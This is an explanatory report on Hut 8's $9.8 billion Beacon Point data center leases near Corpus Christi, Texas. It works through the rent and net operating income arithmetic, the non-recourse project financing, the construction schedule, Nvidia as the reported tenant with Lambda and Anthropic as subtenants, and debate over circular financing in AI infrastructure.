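# Hut 8's $9.8 billion Beacon Point data center lease in Texas: its terms, tenant, financing and construction

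## What was agreed, and the terms needed to judge it

Beacon Point is a data center campus that Hut 8 Corp. is building in Nueces County, Texas, around Corpus Christi. Hut 8 is listed on the Nasdaq and Toronto stock exchanges and is known for mining bitcoin. On 6 May 2026, Hut 8 (2026) announced that a company it did not name had leased 352 megawatts (MW) of computing capacity at the campus for 15 years. Hut 8 puts the total rent for that term at $9.8 billion, or about $25.1 billion if the tenant uses all three five-year renewal options. At the time of the announcement, Hut 8 had a site, a design and a contract for a grid connection, but the data center did not yet exist. The company expected to hand over the first finished part in the third quarter of 2027.

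On 20 July, Hut 8 (2026) announced a second 15-year lease with the same tenant, also for 352 MW and $9.8 billion, on "substantially the same terms". The May lease covers Phase 1 of the campus and the July lease covers Phase 2. Together they use the whole grid connection.

### How a data center landlord earns money

A data center landlord finds land, gets the local utility to connect it to the grid, and puts up a building with cooling and electrical equipment. The tenant brings the computers, which for AI means racks of specialized chips, and decides what to run on them. Under the Beacon Point lease, Hut 8 will supply the building and the electrical capacity, and the tenant will install its own machines. Hut 8 will not sell the use of chips under this contract, though readers could infer that from Bloomberg Law's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026), which describes the lease as one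 to provide computing power.

A neocloud, a newer cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips, loses income when the price of chip time falls. A landlord with a long lease keeps collecting the same rent, provided the tenant can pay and has no right to leave. The landlord instead risks building late or over budget, and later failing to find a new tenant when the lease runs out.

The developer also spends money long before it earns any. It first pays for land and a grid connection, then looks for a tenant. Once a lease is signed, it can borrow most of the construction cost, because lenders can see where the repayments will come from. The tenant starts paying rent only when there is finished space to occupy. That rent goes first to interest and loan repayment, and the owner keeps the rest.

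Hut 8 originally chose Beacon Point to serve American Bitcoin, an affiliated mining company, and switched the site to AI as demand for power grew. Land with a very large grid connection was useful to either customer, which is why Hut 8 calls its method "power-first." The company is still new to collecting rent on AI buildings. Insider Monkey's *Hut 8 (HUT) Has $26.6B in Leases, but Where Is the Revenue?*, published in October 2026, put second-quarter revenue at $74.9 million, of which $72.5 million came from computing services.

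### Megawatts

Hut 8's announcements refer to two kinds of capacity, both measured in megawatts. IT capacity is the electrical power available to the tenant's computers. Utility capacity is the power the grid connection can supply to the whole site, including cooling and electrical losses. Phase 1 has 352 MW of IT capacity and needs about 500 MW of utility capacity, so about 70% of the capacity at the grid connection is for computers.

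The "1 GW" campus in the headlines has 1,000 MW of utility capacity and 704 MW of IT capacity. Mixing the two measures also distorts comparisons between deals. On 1 December 2026, Hut 8 announced an 18-year, $7.2 billion lease at another site, and EconoTimes' *Hut 8 Launches 200 MW AI Data Center Build-Out* (2026) gives its size as about 200 MW of utility capacity. Phase 1 of Beacon Point has 500 MW of utility capacity, so the new project is about two-fifths as large. Comparing the 200 MW with Phase 1's 352 MW of IT capacity would make the new project seem more than half as large.

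### Rent and contract value

The first 15 years of the lease are its base term. The $9.8 billion is the base-term contract value, which is all the rent due in those years, including a 3% rise in the base rent each year. The total is not discounted, so a dollar due in the fifteenth year adds as much to it as a dollar due in the first. At an interest rate of 7%, for example, a dollar due in 15 years is worth about 36 cents today.

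Several larger totals circulate for the same campus. They differ in how many leases they count and in whether they assume renewals.

| Stated value | What it adds up |
|---|---|
| $9.8 billion | Phase 1, base term only |
| $25.1 billion | Phase 1, base term and all three renewals |
| $19.6 billion | Phases 1 and 2, base terms only |
| $50.2 billion | Phases 1 and 2, base terms and all renewals |

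The tenant can choose whether to renew, so about $15.3 billion of the $25.1 billion is rent that no one has yet promised to pay. The same is true of most of the $50.2 billion.

Both leases are triple-net, which means the tenant pays property taxes, insurance and operating costs on top of the rent. If a building earns $100 a year in rent and costs $25 a year in taxes, insurance and upkeep, the landlord keeps the full $100 under a triple-net lease, rather than the $75 it would keep if it paid those costs itself. The tenant also pays any increase in those costs, such as a higher tax bill.

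A take-or-pay clause requires a tenant to pay for the capacity it contracted for, whether or not it uses it. A tenant that contracted for 352 MW but used only 200 MW would still owe rent on all 352 MW. Hut 8's May announcement does not use the phrase. Ordinary fixed rent has much the same effect, since a shop owes its rent even in a month without customers. But leases have exceptions, and the ones that matter here would concern late delivery and loss of power.

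Net operating income (NOI) is rent minus the property costs the landlord cannot pass on to the tenant. It excludes interest, depreciation, head-office costs and tax, so it is useful for comparing buildings but is a poor measure of what shareholders receive. For example, if a landlord collects $100 of rent and bears $3 of property costs, NOI is $97. If it then pays $45 of interest and $10 of head-office costs, it has $42 left before depreciation and tax.

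Hut 8 forecasts that Phase 1 will produce $9.8 billion in net operating income (NOI) over the base term, an average of $655 million a year once the building is fully in use. Because this equals the contract value, Hut 8 is assuming that the tenant will reimburse practically every cost of running the property. The company warns that it may face expenses it cannot recover and does not yet know about.

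### Credit and borrowing

A credit rating of BBB- or better (Baa3 or better from Moody's) counts as investment grade and signals a fairly low risk of default. Hut 8 uses the term for both the tenant, which it calls "high-investment-grade" without giving a rating, and the bonds that pay for construction, known as the project notes. On 9 June 2026 Hut 8 (2026) announced that it had closed the sale of $4.25 billion of these notes. The tenant's rating and the notes' rating are related because the tenant's rent repays the notes, but repayment also depends on somebody finishing the building.

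The project debt is non-recourse, so lenders can claim the project's assets and income but not the parent company's. If, for example, Phase 1 failed with $4 billion still owed, the noteholders could take over the building and the lease, but not Hut 8's bitcoin or its other campuses, unless the parent had given a separate guarantee. Hut 8 would lose whatever it had put into the project. This structure limits the parent's losses but does not make the project itself any safer.

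### Timeline

The events so far, with the three forecast dates at the end:

- December 2025: Hut 8 signs its first AI data center lease, for 245 MW of IT capacity at its River Bend campus. It runs for 15 years and is worth $7 billion, and Google provides a financial backstop, a promise to cover the obligation if the tenant does not.
- 6 May 2026: Hut 8 announces the Phase 1 lease at Beacon Point.
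- 9 June 2026: Hut 8 announces the closing of the $4.25 billion of project notes.
- 20 July 2026: Hut 8 announces the Phase 2 lease, with site preparation under way.
- 28 July 2026: TechNews' *卡位 AI 算力市場！傳輝達豪砸 500 億美元承租德州資料中心* (2026), from a Taiwanese news site, relays a *Financial Times* report that names the chipmaker Nvidia as the tenant.
- 10 August 2026: Hut 8 (2026) responds to a directive from the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, with a public commitment to responsible data center development.
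- 4 November 2026: Hut 8 reports third-quarter results. Phase 1 is on schedule, according to management, and no lease revenue has begun.
- First quarter of 2027 (forecast): energization, the moment the grid connection first delivers power to the site.
- Third quarter of 2027 (forecast): Hut 8 hands over the first data hall of Phase 1. A data hall is a room or section of the building that holds the tenant's computers and changes hands as a unit.
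- Second quarter of 2028 (forecast): Hut 8 hands over the first data hall of Phase 2.

Hut 8 has so far kept to the dates it gave in May. The July announcement repeated the energization date. On the November results call, management described River Bend and Beacon Point Phase 1 as on schedule, according to a summary by Lincoln (2026) in *Hut 8 (NASDAQ:HUT) Posts Quarterly Earnings Results, Beats Estimates By $1.70 EPS*. That is the company's own account, and it does not cover Phase 2, whose 2028 date comes only from the July announcement.

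The forecasts also give only quarters. Energization is expected in the first quarter of 2027 and the first hall in the third, so the gap between them could be anything from three to nine months. Crews need some of that time to test cooling and electrical equipment under load. If the building has several halls, the rest of Phase 1 may be delivered after the first hall. Hut 8's May announcement leaves this unclear, because one passage uses "data hall" for the entire 352 MW design. Until the company gives a date for the last handover, the start of full rent remains uncertain.

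### What has to hold for the deal to pay

The $9.8 billion assumes that Hut 8 delivers all 352 MW and that the tenant then pays for 15 full years. The tenant's actual obligation depends on which events start the rent, what remedies it has if Hut 8 delivers a hall late, and whether it can end the lease early. A broad right to cancel would make the $9.8 billion a much less reliable measure of what the tenant will pay.

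Hut 8 declined to identify the tenant in May, Bloomberg Law reported. If the tenant is Nvidia, as the *Financial Times* reported, then Nvidia has two roles in the project, since Hut 8 had already named it as the technology partner whose reference design the building follows. The tenant's name alone would not establish the credit behind the lease, because large companies often sign leases through subsidiaries. Unless the parent guarantees the lease, the landlord can rely only on the subsidiary's assets.

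Construction also needs funding before rent arrives. The law firm King & Spalding (2026) describes a "multi-billion dollar construction agreement" for Phase 1 between Hut 8 and Jacobs Project Management Co, part of the engineering group Jacobs. According to Lincoln's summary of the November call, management said River Bend and Phase 1 were fully funded by non-recourse debt and did not expect to issue shares for them. That assurance did not cover Phase 2. If cost overruns left Phase 1 short of money, the likely signs would be new borrowing or a new contribution from the parent company.

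The site earns nothing until it has both a finished data hall and electricity. Hut 8 has an agreement with the local grid company, AEP Texas, for the full 1,000 MW, and by July it had bought the critical equipment with the longest delivery times. As of 5 December 2026, the next firm test of the schedule is energization, due in the first quarter of 2027. If Hut 8 hasn't announced it by the end of March, the third-quarter handover will be less credible.

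A project of this size can also face resistance from its neighbors or the state. In June, *Calallen residents worry proposed Hut 8 AI data center will bring noise* (Molina, 2026) reported worries in Calallen, a community in the Corpus Christi area, about noise, the source of the water, strain on the power grid and further development nearby. Governor Abbott's directive followed within about two months. Complaints alone do not stop construction, but new conditions on water, noise or grid use could add cost or delay. The lease determines whether Hut 8 or the tenant would bear them.

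An average NOI of $655 million a year would be more than twice Hut 8's current revenue, annualized from $71.1 million in the third quarter. Hut 8 keeps what remains of that NOI after first paying interest, then repaying the notes and covering head-office spending. Each percentage point of interest on $4.25 billion of notes costs $42.5 million a year while the full amount is outstanding. Hut 8's cash overhead had already risen to $34.8 million in the third quarter, from $19.5 million a year earlier, before the lease brought in any rent.

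## What the lease obliges each side to do

Hut 8 must build the data center, hand it over and keep the structure sound, and the tenant must pay the rent and running costs for 15 years. The contract is not public, so outsiders know only what Hut 8 has disclosed in announcements, filings and calls with analysts. These disclosures cover the price and length of the lease fairly fully but include little about what happens if either side fails to perform.

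### The terms Hut 8 has disclosed

The triple-net terms leave Hut 8 with very few costs. On the *HUT Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive Asher Genoot told analysts that the company pays only to maintain the building's structural frame and the landscaping. By that description, the tenant pays for power and even for repairs to the cooling and electrical equipment. Computers drawing 352 MW around the clock use about 3.1 million megawatt-hours a year, which would cost $154 million at an illustrative price of $50 per megawatt-hour. That is more than a quarter of the estimated first-year rent. Genoot said the leases leave Hut 8 with no exposure to short-term swings in power prices.

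The base rent rises by 3% a year, whatever the rate of inflation. If inflation ran at 4% throughout, the rent in year 15 would buy about 13% less than the rent in year 1. Hut 8 has some protection, because the tenant also pays any increase in running costs.

Hut 8 (2026) described the lease as take-or-pay in its first-quarter results and said the structure was the same as at River Bend. The lease announcement, released the same day, did not specify whether the contract was take-or-pay.

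Genoot also said the company's leases do not allow termination for convenience, which is a right to cancel without giving a reason, usually after a notice period and a fee. A 15-year lease with that right might commit the tenant to only a few years of rent. Without it, the Beacon Point tenant cannot leave just because it needs less computing power or finds a cheaper building. It may still be able to leave for cause, such as if Hut 8 never finishes the building.

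Besides the three renewal options, the May lease gave the tenant a right of first offer on the rest of the campus, which required Hut 8 to offer the tenant that space before offering it to anyone else. Genoot also mentioned a short period of exclusivity. The tenant signed for the space in July.

### The terms that remain private

Hut 8's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) on the July lease, filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, includes the press release but not the lease. Companies can file an important contract later, with a quarterly or annual report, and can black out commercially sensitive passages. If Hut 8 does this, the lease should appear in that report's exhibit list.

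Hut 8 seems to owe compensation if it hands over the building late. The one clue is a remark by Genoot, who told an analyst that both AI projects have spare time in their schedules and that the issue was Hut 8's credibility, not delay damages. He did not say how much the damages would be, when they would start or whether they are capped. Landlords often compensate a tenant for delay with free rent or a daily payment. Many leases also let the tenant cancel after a final deadline. Such a deadline would matter more to Hut 8 than the damages, because the company could lose the whole lease if it missed it.

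Each month's delay in delivering the full 352 MW would hold back about $44 million of rent. Hut 8 would collect that money at the end of the term if the 15 years start at handover, but would lose it if the lease has a fixed end date.

The tenant may lose more from a delay than Hut 8 does. Genoot quoted a long-time operator of very large data centers who cared less about the price than about tens of billions of dollars of chips sitting idle. A customer in that position has good reason to insist on strong remedies. Hut 8 has tried to pass some of the risk to its contractors, and Genoot said their delivery obligations meet Hut 8's commitments to customers. But a contractor that shares Hut 8's deadline has not necessarily agreed to reimburse all of Hut 8's damages.

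Neither the May announcement nor the call covers outages. Take-or-pay requires the tenant to pay for capacity it chooses not to use, but doesn't settle what it owes for capacity that Hut 8 fails to supply. In data center contracts, the landlord usually promises a level of availability, and the rent is cut if the landlord misses it. The tenant at Beacon Point pays for upkeep, so it may also run much of the equipment and could be responsible for failures such as a broken cooling pump. The lease presumably has separate rules for grid failures, which neither side controls.

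Hut 8 also did not say in May what counts as a default, how long the tenant has to correct one, or how much of the remaining rent Hut 8 could then claim. If the tenant left, Hut 8 probably could not leave the building empty and collect all the remaining rent, because Texas law requires a landlord to look for a new tenant, and the new rent reduces what the old tenant owes. In a bankruptcy, federal law lets the tenant reject the lease and limits the landlord's claim for future rent to at most three years' worth. This risk is remote with a highly rated tenant, but less so if the company that signed is a subsidiary with few assets of its own.

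The May material also does not cover assignment or subletting. An assignment transfers the lease to another company, while a sublease lets another company use the space but leaves the original tenant owing the rent. Hut 8 would want the original tenant to remain liable in either case. Otherwise, a company with a strong credit rating could sign the lease and later pass it to a weaker one, leaving the noteholders to rely on the weaker company's rent.

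### The rent, year by year

Hut 8's announcements do not give the rent for each year, but it can be estimated from the $9.8 billion total, the 15-year term and the 3% annual increase. If the rent in year 1 is R, it is 1.03 × R in year 2 and 1.03¹⁴ × R in year 15. The 15 years of rent add up to about 18.6 × R, so the first-year rent is about $9.8 billion ÷ 18.6, or $527 million.

| Year of the lease | Estimated rent that year | Per kilowatt of IT capacity, per month | Total since the start |
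|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $527 million | $125 | $0.5 billion |
| 5 | $593 million | $140 | $2.8 billion |
| 10 | $688 million | $163 | $6.0 billion |
| 15 | $797 million | $189 | $9.8 billion |
| 20, if renewed | $924 million | $219 | $14.2 billion |
| 30, if renewed | $1,242 million | $294 | $25.1 billion |

These estimates assume that the tenant starts paying for all 352 MW on the same day and gets no rent-free months. If Hut 8 hands over the space in stages, the first year will bring in less than $527 million. If the tenant gets rent-free months, later rents must be higher than the table shows for the total to reach $9.8 billion.

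The lease brings in about $2.8 billion in its first five years and about $3.8 billion in its last five. Hut 8 doesn't discount the $9.8 billion total, so it doesn't have to choose an interest rate, but this makes a long lease look better than a short one at the same rent.

Once the tenant has moved in, outsiders should be able to check the estimates. US accounting rules require landlords to list the rent they expect from their leases in each of the next five years.

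### How the price compares with other leases

First-year rent per kilowatt is a fairer comparison than the headline total because it does not depend on the length of the lease. Hut 8's other AI leases are the easiest to compare. One is the River Bend lease of December 2025, with 245 MW of IT capacity and 330 MW of utility capacity, and the other is the lease announced on 1 December 2026. The later lease also has a 3% yearly increase, according to secwatch.observer's *Hut 8 signs 18-year $7.2B lease with frontier AI developer* (2026), an automated summary of the company's filing. The estimates below assume the same increase at River Bend.

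| Lease | Estimated first-year rent | Per kilowatt of utility capacity, per month | Per kilowatt of IT capacity, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| River Bend, December 2025 | $376 million | $95 | $128 |
| Beacon Point Phase 1, May 2026 | $527 million | $88 | $125 |
| 200 MW lease, December 2026 | $308 million | $128 | Not given |

Beacon Point's tenant pays about 3% less per kilowatt of IT capacity than River Bend's. The December 2026 tenant pays roughly 45% more per kilowatt of utility capacity than Beacon Point's. The higher price may partly reflect speed, since the December site already has power and Hut 8 aims to finish the work in the second quarter of 2027. The tenant's credit may also matter, because landlords usually charge more when they are less sure of being paid. secwatch.observer describes the tenant as a developer of frontier AI models and does not mention an investment-grade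 rating. The December building might also turn more of its grid power into IT capacity. The published figures are too few to separate these explanations.

Genoot said Hut 8's redesign of the Beacon Point building raised IT capacity from 224 MW to 352 MW and the base-term contract value from $6.2 billion to $9.8 billion. The price stayed at about $28 million per megawatt over 15 years, so practically all of the extra $3.6 billion came from leasing more capacity.

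Genoot also told analysts that Hut 8 could probably have pushed for another $5 to $10 per kilowatt a month on some deals, but preferred terms that would bring customers back. For Phase 1, that increase would have added $21 million to $42 million in the first year, and about $0.4 billion to $0.8 billion over the base term. Outsiders cannot check whether the tenant would have agreed. An analyst at the investment bank Needham & Company suggested on the same call that Hut 8's rents were already attractive compared with those of some listed rivals. The tenant returned within 11 weeks and signed at the same price.

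### What the renewals are worth

Carrying the 3% increase through year 30 gives $25.1 billion, the figure Hut 8 announced, so that figure seems to assume that the rent never resets to the market level. The same method gives about $21.3 billion over 38 years for the December lease, which has two ten-year renewals. That matches the total in secwatch.observer.

The match could mean either that the contracts fix the renewal rent in advance or that Hut 8 assumes 3% growth when it adds up renewals. The Next Web's *Hut 8 signs a 15-year, $9.8bn lease for the first phase* describes the extensions as having pre-agreed terms. In its May announcement, Hut 8 gave only the number and length of the options and the total if the tenant uses them all.

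If the renewal rent is fixed, the tenant can choose in about 2042 whether to renew at a first-year rent of around $194 per kilowatt a month. It can renew if similar space costs more elsewhere, or, if it costs less, leave or use the threat of leaving to bargain for a lower rent. Hut 8 would miss out on most of any rise in market rents and still lose from a fall. The locked-in price, which The Next Web counts as good for Hut 8, would benefit the company only if the tenant decided to pay it.

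If the rent instead resets to the market level, Hut 8 would benefit if market rents rise. The $25.1 billion figure would then be a guess about rents in the 2040s and 2050s for a building whose cooling and wiring suit the chips of the late 2020s.

Assuming 3% annual increases, the three renewals would add about $4.4 billion, $5.1 billion and $5.9 billion, respectively. The largest amount depends on a decision that would not be made until around 2052.

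### Why NOI nearly equals rent

The $9.8 billion in rent averages about $653 million a year over 15 years, nearly the same as the $655 million of average annual NOI that Hut 8 expects. The small difference is probably due to rounding. When an analyst at Rosenblatt Securities asked whether this meant a 100% margin, Genoot replied that more than 99.9% of the rent would become NOI.

That leaves less than about $700,000 a year for the structure and the landscaping. One large repair could use up several years of that money, but even a $10 million repair would reduce NOI over the base term by only about 0.1%. Hut 8's NOI is much more likely to fall short of the forecast because rent starts late or stops early than because maintenance costs too much.

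Estimated rent is $128 million below the $655 million average in the first year and does not pass it until year 9. Comparing the early loan payments with the average therefore overstates how easily Hut 8 can cover them.

Hut 8's reported revenue could give the same impression. If the contract counts as an operating lease, US accounting rules would generally require Hut 8 to spread the fixed rent evenly over the term. It would then report about $653 million of rent in the first full year but collect only about $527 million in cash. The balance sheet would show the difference as rent recorded but not yet received.

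The $655 million is also not a forecast of profit. In May, Hut 8 declined to reconcile its NOI forecast with operating income, the closest standard accounting measure, saying it could not estimate some items without unreasonable effort. It warned that other companies may calculate NOI differently.

### The second lease

The July lease has the same 3% increase and expected NOI as the first one, according to Benzinga's *Hut 8 Enters 15-Year, $9.8B Capacity Lease For 352MW* (2026). With both buildings fully in use, average NOI for the campus would be $1.31 billion a year. The opening rent appears to be the same as for Phase 1, even though the first Phase 2 hall is due about nine months later.

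If Hut 8 delivers on time and each term starts at handover, Phase 1 rent should run from late 2027 to late 2042, and Phase 2 rent from the second quarter of 2028 to 2043. The payments will extend beyond the next fifteen years, the period over which The Tech Capital, a trade publication, reported that the two contracts would generate $19.6 billion.

Each lease has its own three renewal options. The tenant could therefore renew one lease and not the other, and Hut 8 will reach the $50.2 billion total only if the tenant exercises all six options. The phrase "substantially the same terms" also means that the clauses Hut 8 has not published may differ between the leases, possibly including those on default. If the tenant stopped paying for one building, Hut 8 might or might not be able to treat that as a breach of both leases. This matters because the same tenant accounted for almost three-quarters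 of the base-term rent in Hut 8's AI leases in July.

### An unexplained $1.6 billion

Hut 8's AI leases totaled $26.6 billion in July, made up of $9.8 billion for each phase of Beacon Point and $7 billion for River Bend. Hut 8's *Power-first execution model compounds* (2026) gave the same total on 4 August, and an Insider Monkey headline still used it in October. According to a summary on secwatch.observer, a new $7.2 billion lease raised the total to $35.4 billion on 1 December. The total just before that lease must therefore have been about $28.2 billion, $1.6 billion more than in August. The summary also puts the increase at 26%, which fits a starting total of $28.2 billion but not $26.6 billion.

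secwatch.observer gives no cause for the change, but its other figures help to narrow it down. Hut 8 does not seem to have leased another site in the meantime. Its AI leases covered about 1,530 MW of utility capacity after the December deal. Without the new 200 MW, that leaves the same 1,330 MW that Hut 8 reported in July.

A higher rent also looks unlikely. Raising the rent on the existing leases would have added more than $1.6 billion to the total with all renewals. That total was about $67.8 billion just before the December lease and an estimated $68 billion in July, made up of $50.2 billion for Beacon Point and about $17.9 billion for River Bend. The River Bend estimate assumes the same renewals and yearly increase as at Beacon Point. So the total rent for the base terms rose, while the total including renewals stayed about the same.

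This pattern would appear if a tenant had committed early to some optional years, lengthening the base term without moving the final end date. One extra year on each Beacon Point lease would add about $1.6 billion, and two extra years on one of them would add about $1.7 billion. About two and a half more years at River Bend would add a similar amount, so one can't tell from the arithmetic which lease changed, or whether any did. Hut 8 may also have changed how it counts the base terms.

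The amendment in the December filing concerned space for American Bitcoin's mining machines. Its payments total at most about $461 million, too little to account for the difference. As of 5 December 2026, there is no public sign that Hut 8 and its tenant have amended the Beacon Point leases, though an amendment would be consistent with the numbers. An explanation is most likely to be in the third-quarter report from November or the annual report due in early 2027. If the base term at Beacon Point is now longer than 15 years, more of the rent is certain than the May and July announcements suggested.

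## Who the tenant is and how far its credit can be relied on

Hut 8 has not named the tenant. The Financial Times and The Wall Street Journal both identified it as Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. The Journal also reported that Nvidia will pass space on to a smaller cloud company. If so, one of the world's most profitable companies owes the rent on a building that others will use. Hut 8 would rely on Nvidia's credit for far longer than the first chips will last, and its claim to the rent could weaken if Nvidia transfers the lease.

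### What Hut 8 has disclosed

Hut 8 describes the tenant as "high-investment-grade". In a filing of 4 June, when it offered the project notes to investors, it defined that term as a rating of AA- or higher "as of the date hereof". AA- is the fourth-highest of the ten investment-grade ratings used by the rating agency S&P. Several large technology companies have had ratings that high, so the definition does not identify the tenant.

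Hut 8 applied the rating to the tenant itself, which makes it less likely that a subsidiary with few assets signed the lease. A newly formed subsidiary would not normally have a rating. But Hut 8 could have been loosely describing a subsidiary with a rated parent.

The rating also reflects the tenant's credit on a single day and could change. Hut 8 did not say in the filing whether the tenant must keep its rating or, if it loses that rating, provide security such as a bank guarantee.

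Hut 8 also referred to the lease "as amended", so the two sides seem to have changed it at least once by early June. That change doesn't explain the extra $1.6 billion, because Hut 8's total still didn't include that amount in August.

### The evidence for Nvidia

The Financial Times reported on 28 July that Nvidia had signed both leases, citing five people familiar with the deal. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to its article *Nvidia behind $50 billion lease on Texas data center, FT reports* (2026). Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it. A spokesperson said only that the company was working with partners to build AI infrastructure faster, according to 张's *从卖芯片到租机房，英伟达500亿数据中心租约曝光*. Hut 8 did not respond. The Next Web's *Nvidia is the mystery tenant behind Hut 8’s $50bn Texas data centre* suggests that a confidentiality clause explains the silence, since Hut 8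 would otherwise have good reason to advertise such a tenant.

The Wall Street Journal then reported on 31 August that Nvidia would lease the data center and that Lambda, a cloud company in San Jose, would pay Nvidia for access to it. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic signs $35 bln computing deal with startup backed by Nvidia* describes that report. AFP and Reuters each found a source for Lambda's contract with its customer, the AI developer Anthropic, but AFP relied on the Journal for Nvidia's part in the deal.

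The nearest thing to confirmation is an August statement by Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, that Nvidia had signed data center leases of about 15 years that would begin in fiscal 2028 and 2029, as quoted by Peddie in *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27*. Nvidia's fiscal years end in late January, so those two run from early 2027 to early 2029. The first halls of Phase 1 and Phase 2 are due in 2027 and 2028, so one handover would fall in each fiscal year. Kress did not mention Hut 8 or Texas in those remarks, and Nvidia may have signed similar leases elsewhere.

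Together, the reports make Nvidia the probable tenant, though as of 5 December 2026 neither Hut 8 nor Nvidia appears to have confirmed them. Hut 8's accounts may never name the tenant, because US accounting rules require a company to disclose that one customer supplies 10% or more of its revenue, but not who that customer is.

### Who would pay whom

The Financial Times reported in July that Nvidia might sublet the site to neoclouds that buy its chips. Lambda is one such company, and Nvidia has invested in it. Lambda has agreed to supply Anthropic with computing power under a six-year, $35 billion deal. It will install Nvidia chips at the Hut 8 site without having to find or lease the space itself, according to a Quartz report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Signs $35 Billion Cloud Deal With Nvidia-Backed Lambda* (2026).

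On these accounts, money would pass along the following chain:

| Who pays | Who receives | What the payment is for | Known amount | If the payer stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lambda | Computing power | $35 billion over six years | Lambda needs another customer |
| Lambda | Nvidia | Use of the building | Not public | Nvidia still owes rent and needs another subtenant |
| Nvidia | Hut 8's project company | Rent | $9.8 billion per phase over 15 years | Hut 8 needs another tenant |
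| Hut 8's project company | Noteholders | Interest and repayment | $4.25 billion borrowed for Phase 1 | Noteholders can take over the project |

Lambda also has to pay for the chips. Neither its terms with Nvidia nor the source of the money is public.

Reports disagree about how much of the campus Lambda will get. Bloomberg, as relayed by Quartz, puts it at about 350 MW, or one phase. *앤트로픽, 美 데이터센터 47조원 계약…700㎿ 확보* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the Journal's story, puts it at 700 MW, or both phases. Judging by price, Lambda has probably taken one phase. Anthropic also has a six-year, $45 billion contract with the cloud company Nscale, which 정 puts at 460 MW. That is about $16.3 million per megawatt a year. The Lambda contract comes to $16.7 million if it covers 350 MW, and half that if it covers 700 MW. If Lambda has taken only one phase, the other has no publicly known user.

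The chain exists because Lambda could not have offered Hut 8 the same security. At the time of the deal, Lambda was trying to raise up to $3 billion at a valuation of $12 billion or more, according to 金融界's *Anthropic再签350亿美元算力大单* (2026). The base-term rent for one phase equals most of that valuation. Bankers estimate that backing from a large technology company can cut the cost of financing a data center by about half, according to 钟's *500亿美元得州数据中心神秘租户身份揭晓* (2026).

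A project in Ohio helps explain Nvidia's motive. Nvidia is guaranteeing part of the lease payments there for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Nvidia estimates in *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* that each generation of equipment at the 4.25-gigawatt site could bring it $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue. At the same rate, 352 MW would hold $12 billion to $17 billion of Nvidia equipment. Nvidia keeps about 75% of its revenue after the direct cost of its products, so one generation of equipment would earn it roughly $9 billion to $12 billion, about as much as the total rent for Phase 1 over 15 years.

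By that arithmetic, Nvidia could roughly break even without collecting anything from a subtenant. But this counts the whole profit on the chips as a gain from the lease. Nvidia gains much less from the lease if it could have sold the same chips to a customer with its own building.

### Who loses if a subtenant fails

If Anthropic stopped paying in the third year, Lambda would lose its income from the site and might then miss its payments to Nvidia. In that case, Nvidia would have to find another cloud company and absorb any drop in price, while still paying Hut 8 in full. If Nvidia had sold the chips to Lambda on credit, it could lose money on those too.

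Even if no one defaults, the data center could lose Anthropic as a user before the lease ends, because Anthropic's contract lasts six years and the lease lasts 15. Only about $3.4 billion of the estimated Phase 1 rent falls due in the first six years, leaving about $6.4 billion, or 65%, for the remaining nine. Unless Anthropic renews, Nvidia or Lambda will have to find a new user around 2033, at the market price for computing power at that time.

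Hut 8 has this protection only as long as Nvidia remains liable for the rent, as it would under a sublease. The Journal's account, in which Lambda pays Nvidia, suggests a sublease. But Kress said of Nvidia's 15-year leases, "We expect to reassign these leases to third parties," which suggests an assignment. Even after an assignment, the original tenant normally still owes the rent under US law if the new one does not pay, unless the landlord has released the original tenant.

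If Hut 8 released Nvidia from liability for the rent, a company such as Lambda would owe it alone, which would change the deal more than any likely fall in Nvidia's rating. Hut 8 has little reason to agree to this without getting something in return, and the noteholders probably have a say. But Hut 8 may already have agreed to release Nvidia if the new tenant meets certain conditions. The first public sign of a release might be an announcement that the tenant has changed, or a rating agency's comment on the notes.

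### The worry about circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier funds demand for its own products. Nvidia has invested in both Lambda and Anthropic. Anthropic will pay Lambda, and Lambda will use Nvidia's chips in a building that Nvidia rents. Some of Nvidia's revenue may therefore have started out as its own money.

张 reports that critics say such deals distort incentives, lead to bad decisions and magnify losses if demand for AI disappoints. A supplier that finances its customers can also mistake its own spending for demand. Sal Naro, chief investment officer of Coherence Credit Strategies, objected to opaque off-balance-sheet deals and warned that they could lead to rating downgrades. According to 钟, some analysts compare the pattern to the 2008 subprime mortgage crisis, with computing power in place of houses.

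The investor Tunguz (2026) sees signs of strain in Nvidia's accounts. In the quarter to July, customers took an average of 60 days to pay, up from 45, and owed Nvidia $63 billion. Nvidia also held $101 billion of equity in AI startups and neoclouds that buy its chips. The slower payment might mean that Nvidia is giving weaker customers more time, or it might just reflect large deliveries late in the quarter.

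Nvidia denies that the Ohio deal is circular financing. In its own question-and-answer text, it says that "OpenAI will pay the lease." It adds that the site will outlast several generations of chips and that another customer could take over the capacity if OpenAI left.

The first part of that reply does not apply to Texas, because Nvidia would owe the rent at Beacon Point from the start, whereas in Ohio OpenAI is the tenant and Nvidia's guarantee is limited. The amount Lambda pays Nvidia therefore matters a great deal. If Lambda's payments cover the full rent, Nvidia is mainly lending its credit rating. If they cover much less, Nvidia is in effect giving a customer a discount on chips by subsidizing the building, and its chip sales look more profitable than they are.

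Nvidia's investments are also too small to fund all of Anthropic's spending. In November 2025 Nvidia committed up to $10 billion to Anthropic, which would cover less than two years of the Lambda contract. In 2026 Anthropic had signed computing deals worth at least $135 billion by the start of September, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Most of that money will have to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors. If they stop paying, there will be losses whether or not the financing was circular.

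Circular financing matters less to Hut 8 as long as Nvidia is liable, because Nvidia owes the rent whatever its subtenants do. The site's main attraction was its secured grid connection, according to InternetUA's *Nvidia орендує дата-центр у Техасі за $50 мільярдів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Financial Times story. The connection would help Nvidia find another subtenant, or Hut 8 another tenant, as long as large grid connections remain hard to get.

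### The jump in the cost of insuring Nvidia's debt

A credit default swap is a contract that pays out if a borrower defaults, so its price tends to rise when investors worry more about default. On Monday 27 July, the price of five-year swaps on Nvidia rose by as much as 14 basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, to about 82. At that price, insuring $10 million of Nvidia's debt costs about $82,000 a year. 张 reports that this was the largest rise within a day since the swaps began trading actively the previous November.

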